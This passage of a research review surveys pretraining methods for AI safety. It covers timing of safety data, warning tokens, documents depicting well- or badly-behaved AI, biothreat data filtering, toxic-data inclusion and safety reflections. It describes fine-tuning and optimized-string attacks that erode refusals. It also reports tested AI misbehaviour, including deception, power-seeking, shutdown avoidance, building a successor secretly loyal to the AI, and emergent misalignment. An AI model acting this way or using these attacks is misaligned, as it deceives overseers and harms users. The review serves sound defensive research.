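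The team added the ingredients one after another, so each one's measured contribution might depend on the order. Each ingredient also increased the total amount of safety-related text. The moral-education articles, which contain no refusals, may have helped by teaching the reasons for refusing, or simply by giving the model more practice with the same subjects.

The lowest rate is hard to compare with the others because the warning tokens depend heavily on SafeBeam, which anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out. When the team introduced the tokens only in post-training, the rate after GSM8K was about 30%. But that model had ordinary pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. The comparison therefore exaggerates the benefit of introducing the tokens early.

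GSM8K is also a fairly mild test. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on everyday instructions, refusals weakened in far more of them than with GSM8K, so safety pretraining might protect less well against instruction data.

### When to introduce the safety data

Sam and colleagues used the same ingredients to study when to introduce safety data. Their models also had 1.7 billion weights, and each trained on 600 billion tokens. One model received the safety data from the start. Two others trained only on harmless text at first, one for 20% of pretraining and the other for 60%. A fourth trained only on harmless text throughout. All four then had the same post-training, followed by one pass through GSM8K.

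The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. Standard decoding here means sampling each token from the ten most likely, in proportion to their probabilities.

| Test | Safest with standard decoding | Safest with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | Start at 20% or 60% | Start at 0% |
| After post-training | Start at 20% or 60% | Start at 0% |
| After GSM8K | Start at 20% | Start at 0% |
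| Attack with optimized text | Little difference | Start at 20% or 60% |

In the last test, an algorithm searched for a string of text that would make the model comply when added to a harmful request.

Before post-training, the model trained only on harmless text was the least safe under standard decoding. This agrees with the earlier experiment's result for text with a score of 0. A model can attempt to answer a dangerous request without having been trained on dangerous instructions, and this model's training data also contained no refusals.

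Sam and colleagues suggest that a short period of ordinary training gives the model a general grasp of language, so that safety behavior taught afterward integrates more deeply. SafeBeam may benefit from the earliest start because it needs a dependable link between the warning token and harmful content. Linear probes gave the second idea some support, since they separated safe from harmful text most accurately in the models that received the safety data earliest, especially when the data included warning tokens.

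However, the model that best separated harmful from harmless text was not the one whose refusals lasted best under standard decoding. Cao and colleagues likewise found that models could stop refusing while their features still distinguished harmful requests almost perfectly. Clearer features help a method like SafeBeam that reads them, but don't guarantee that the model will refuse harmful requests.

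The later safety data was introduced, the less of it a model was trained on: 600, 480, 240 or 0 billion tokens, if the altered mix filled the rest of pretraining. Sam and colleagues reply that more of this data did not consistently make the models safer, so timing must matter as well. Their results show that more is not always better, but amount alone could still explain them if 480 billion tokens is closer to the best amount than 600 or 240 billion.

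A cleaner experiment would give every model 240 billion tokens of the altered mix and vary only when they appear in pretraining, much as Feng and colleagues did with ordinary skills. Repeating the pretraining runs would also help. The error bars for standard decoding come from sampling each model's answers five times, so they don't measure how much models trained on the same data with different random seeds would differ.

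Starting early did not appear to harm general ability. Average benchmark accuracy was 37.2% with a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% with harmless text alone. Under standard decoding, models with an earlier start also answered harmless requests slightly more often.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Refusing a request is one kind of safety behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* examines whether a model chooses to deceive people, seek power or avoid shutdown when it has the opportunity. Web text contains many stories and essays about AI systems that do these things. A model that learns to predict such text might behave the same way when told it is an AI assistant.

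The team pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. For some models, they added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the data and described an AI behaving either well or badly in a high-stakes situation. For another model, they removed most discussion of AI from the training data.

They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions. The rest came from textbook material that the team had not used to write documents. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

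| Pretraining data | Covered scenarios | Held-out scenarios | Covered scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The tests in the last column included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that instruction, the rates after post-training were 13% for the model whose pretraining data included documents about well-behaved AI and 35% for the model pretrained on unaltered data. All the models had the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, so this large difference came from the pretraining data, and post-training did not erase it.

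The good results on held-out scenarios show that the model had not just memorized answers. But the effect seems to require documents fairly close to the behavior in question, not just any added text. The synthetic data included thousands of documents for each covered scenario, and the held-out questions concerned the same general risks. When the team used fiction instead, such as classic novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, the models improved much less. The documents about well-behaved AI also had little effect on most general personality tests.

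The experiment has other limits. The team trained only one model per condition, because each took about 20,000 GPU hours. The error bars therefore show variation across eight ways of presenting the questions, not across training runs. The models also only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. Average performance on ordinary benchmarks was two to four percentage points lower than with unaltered data, depending on when the team added the documents.

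### Adding the documents late

Adding a much smaller set of documents near the end of pretraining worked almost as well. The team added them only during the 50 billion tokens of higher-quality training, or in a further stage of one billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The table again shows the rate of misaligned choices in covered scenarios, this time without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

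| When the team added the documents | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% |
| Last 50 billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% |
| Further stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% |

The model that received the documents last behaved best before post-training, but its rate of unsafe behavior then rose by 14 points. The rate rose by only 4 points in the model that received documents throughout pretraining, which saw eleven times as many. Judged by the change, adding documents throughout gave much better protection, but that model finished only two points ahead, which may mean nothing with one run per condition. The rate rose most, by 18 points, in the model that received the documents during the last 50 billion tokens, which ended well behind both.

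Documents about misbehaving AI can also have opposite effects on the finished model, depending on when they appear and how many there are. When the team included them throughout, the model behaved better after post-training than the one trained on unaltered data. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to correct. When the same kind of documents came late, the models chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time after post-training, compared with 35% for unaltered data.

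Late insertion is convenient for developers because they can apply it to a model that has already finished most of its pretraining. Late insertion also makes the choice between early and late exposure less clear than the work on ordinary skills suggests. Feng and colleagues compared pretraining with post-training, but did not compare the beginning of pretraining with its end.

### Does the good conduct survive further training?

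*Alignment Pretraining* continued training the finished models on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Whatever their pretraining data, the models made misaligned choices at roughly the same rates as after post-training. They did not show the drift back toward pretrained behavior that the elasticity theory might have predicted.

This shows that the advantage from the added documents can last through a lot of harmless training. But the model with unaltered pretraining data did not get worse either, so the result doesn't show whether the documents protected the behavior from erosion.

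The further training also used data that was familiar to the models. The multiple-choice questions had appeared late in pretraining and again in post-training, and the Python examples came from the same family of post-training data. Repeating familiar data acts partly like replay, so an unfamiliar and narrower dataset could do more damage.

In another experiment, the team tested whether alignment pretraining would prevent emergent misalignment by training the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. All four models became broadly misaligned on all three datasets, and no type of pretraining gave consistently better results. For example, after training on the financial data, the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

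The Python exercises in one test have little to do with how a model treats people, whereas the bad advice in the other directly trains it to give answers that could hurt them. The team did not measure which features the two kinds of training changed, but this difference would fit the linear theory of Feng and colleagues, in which early exposure gives no protection against data that train the opposite behavior.

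### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The experiments with refusals suggest that removing harmful text from pretraining data can make a model less safe. But removing such text to keep a model from learning dangerous facts has produced one of the most durable safeguards so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological threats.

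Their stricter filter removed the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list. A less strict version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the last stage of pretraining and restored those classified as acceptable. The team tested the models with harmless biology questions on topics related to dangerous work. The filtered models scored much lower on these questions, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

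The team compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts how a model processes text about a forbidden subject. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subject. Even when deliberately trained on related scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the filtered models learned the subject only slowly. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

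The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. They did well when a question came with a scientific paper's summary that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defenses withstood both further training and access to the relevant text. The team also tried adding documents with false biological claims to make the models' ignorance more durable, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

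Unsurprisingly, the model remains ignorant after harmless fine-tuning, since Wikipedia articles that don't contain the missing facts can't teach it those facts. This also fits the linear theory, in which an absent feature stays absent, except that here the developers want this outcome.

### Including toxic text

Some models should recognize offensive language and avoid using it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether including such language in pretraining data could make it easier to remove from a model's output. They pretrained models with about a billion weights on roughly 20 billion tokens of clean web text, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the mixture, and the team trained two models at each level.

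They propose that rare concepts share directions in the model's features with unrelated ones. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for one feature, with length 1, its *entanglement* is its largest overlap with any other feature:

*E*ᵢ = the largest |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* other than *i*.

If the two directions overlap by 0.8, moving the model's internal state one unit along the first also moves it 0.8 units along the other. Trying to suppress toxicity could therefore disturb an unrelated ability. Some overlap is unavoidable when a model has more features than dimensions. The team's small test network had 12 features in 4 dimensions, so the largest overlap had to be at least √(8/44), or about 0.43. When the team gave a rare feature more training data, its entanglement fell.

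Training the language models on 4chan posts made toxicity easier for linear probes to detect, but it also made the models more toxic before any correction. The table compares models trained on clean data with models trained on 10% toxic data. It shows their toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, from one of the team's two tests.

| Correction | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
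| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |

*Steering* shifts some of a model's internal features away from the toxic direction while the model generates text, without changing its weights. Weak steering hardly affected how well either model predicted ordinary text. Strong steering reduced toxicity further but harmed text prediction more in the model trained with toxic data than in the one trained only on clean data. Adding more than 10% toxic data made steering less effective, though it still worked better than with clean data alone.

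Every model was trained on the same amount of clean text, so the benefit did not require removing ordinary data. But adding 4chan text also increased the total amount of data and introduced another kind of writing. Training a model with the same number of extra tokens from a polite forum instead would show how much of the benefit came specifically from toxic text.

These experiments show that bad examples can make later correction more effective. The team did not fine-tune the corrected models on an unrelated task and measure toxicity again, so whether the correction lasts remains untested.

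### Why ignorance and good conduct may need different data

O'Brien and colleagues propose that the effect of filtering depends on whether developers want to remove *knowledge* or a *propensity*, a tendency to behave in a certain way. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing them can leave a model without it. Being rude or trying to help with a harmful request doesn't require such precise information. A model can do either by combining ordinary language with its general tendency to follow instructions, even if its training data contained no harmful dialogues.

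Lasting good conduct also requires the model to do something, such as recognize a dangerous request and decline it. Pretraining therefore has to supply the features that behavior depends on, and examples of harm can help build them. If the goal is instead for the model to stay ignorant of dangerous material, the same examples may teach it what developers want to leave out, so the two goals may require very different pretraining data.

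O'Brien and colleagues found some support for the distinction when they tested models from Maini and colleagues. Models pretrained on filtered data did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models pretrained without filtering. Examples of bad answers in the prompt could also make the filtered models misbehave.

The distinction is still a hypothesis, and some evidence doesn't fit it neatly. Misaligned choices reflect a propensity, but in *Alignment Pretraining*, removing discussion of AI from the pretraining data reduced them from 45% to 31% before post-training. The advantage shrank after post-training. Adding good examples worked much better, and removal added little when the data already included documents about well-behaved AI.

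The evidence against filtering for good conduct is also weaker than it looks. In the GSM8K experiment by Maini and colleagues, training only on harmless text raised the final harmful-response rate by five points. That increase is well within the variation Cao and colleagues found between random seeds, though they tested other models. A direct test would remove dangerous facts from one copy of the pretraining data and harmful conversations from another, then measure each model's knowledge and refusals before and after the same fine-tuning.

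### Harm inferred from harmless facts

Even careful filtering can leave enough information for a model to work out what the developers removed. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Saying that a certain drug causes heart failure counts as harmless, because patients need such warnings, but answering someone who wants to know which drug would cause heart failure counts as harmful. A model that learns the warning can reverse it to answer the harmful question.

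The team trained models with 135 million weights on different versions of this world, taught them to refuse harmful questions, and then fine-tuned them on harmless data. The harmful-response rate after fine-tuning was 43.2% when only the explicitly harmful statements were removed from pretraining, and 62.0% when those statements were rewritten as warnings. Only removing every mention of a harmful effect brought the rate close to zero, but this also lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%.

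They propose inserting *safety reflections* into the pretraining text instead. After every passage of up to about 100 words, a small classifier adds a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". An unsafe verdict ends the text, so the model learns to stop when it recognizes harmful content. Post-training uses the same format. In the artificial world, this method reduced the final rate to 2.2% while keeping accuracy on harmless questions at 75%.

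The team then tried the method on a model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary web text. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, its harmful-response rate was near zero. But the team assumed that the developer still controlled both fine-tuning and use, and so could mix about 30 post-training examples into the new data and start every answer with the token that opens a reflection.

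Removing both aids raised the rate after harmless fine-tuning from 0% to 20.75%, and the rate after fine-tuning on harmful answers from 7% to 79.5%. The test without aids is more relevant for a model whose weights anyone can download, since its developer cannot require users to include old examples or keep the reflection token.

In the same experiment, with the two aids in place, a model that had learned reflections only in post-training stayed about as safe after harmless fine-tuning as one that had also practiced them in pretraining. But the practice in pretraining raised the share of unsafe answers the model caught from 80% to 91%, and it made the reflections last longer when the new data taught harmful behavior. Fine-tuning both models on harmless data without the aids would show whether this practice also protects against ordinary fine-tuning, after which Li, Tang and colleagues found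 a substantial loss of safety.
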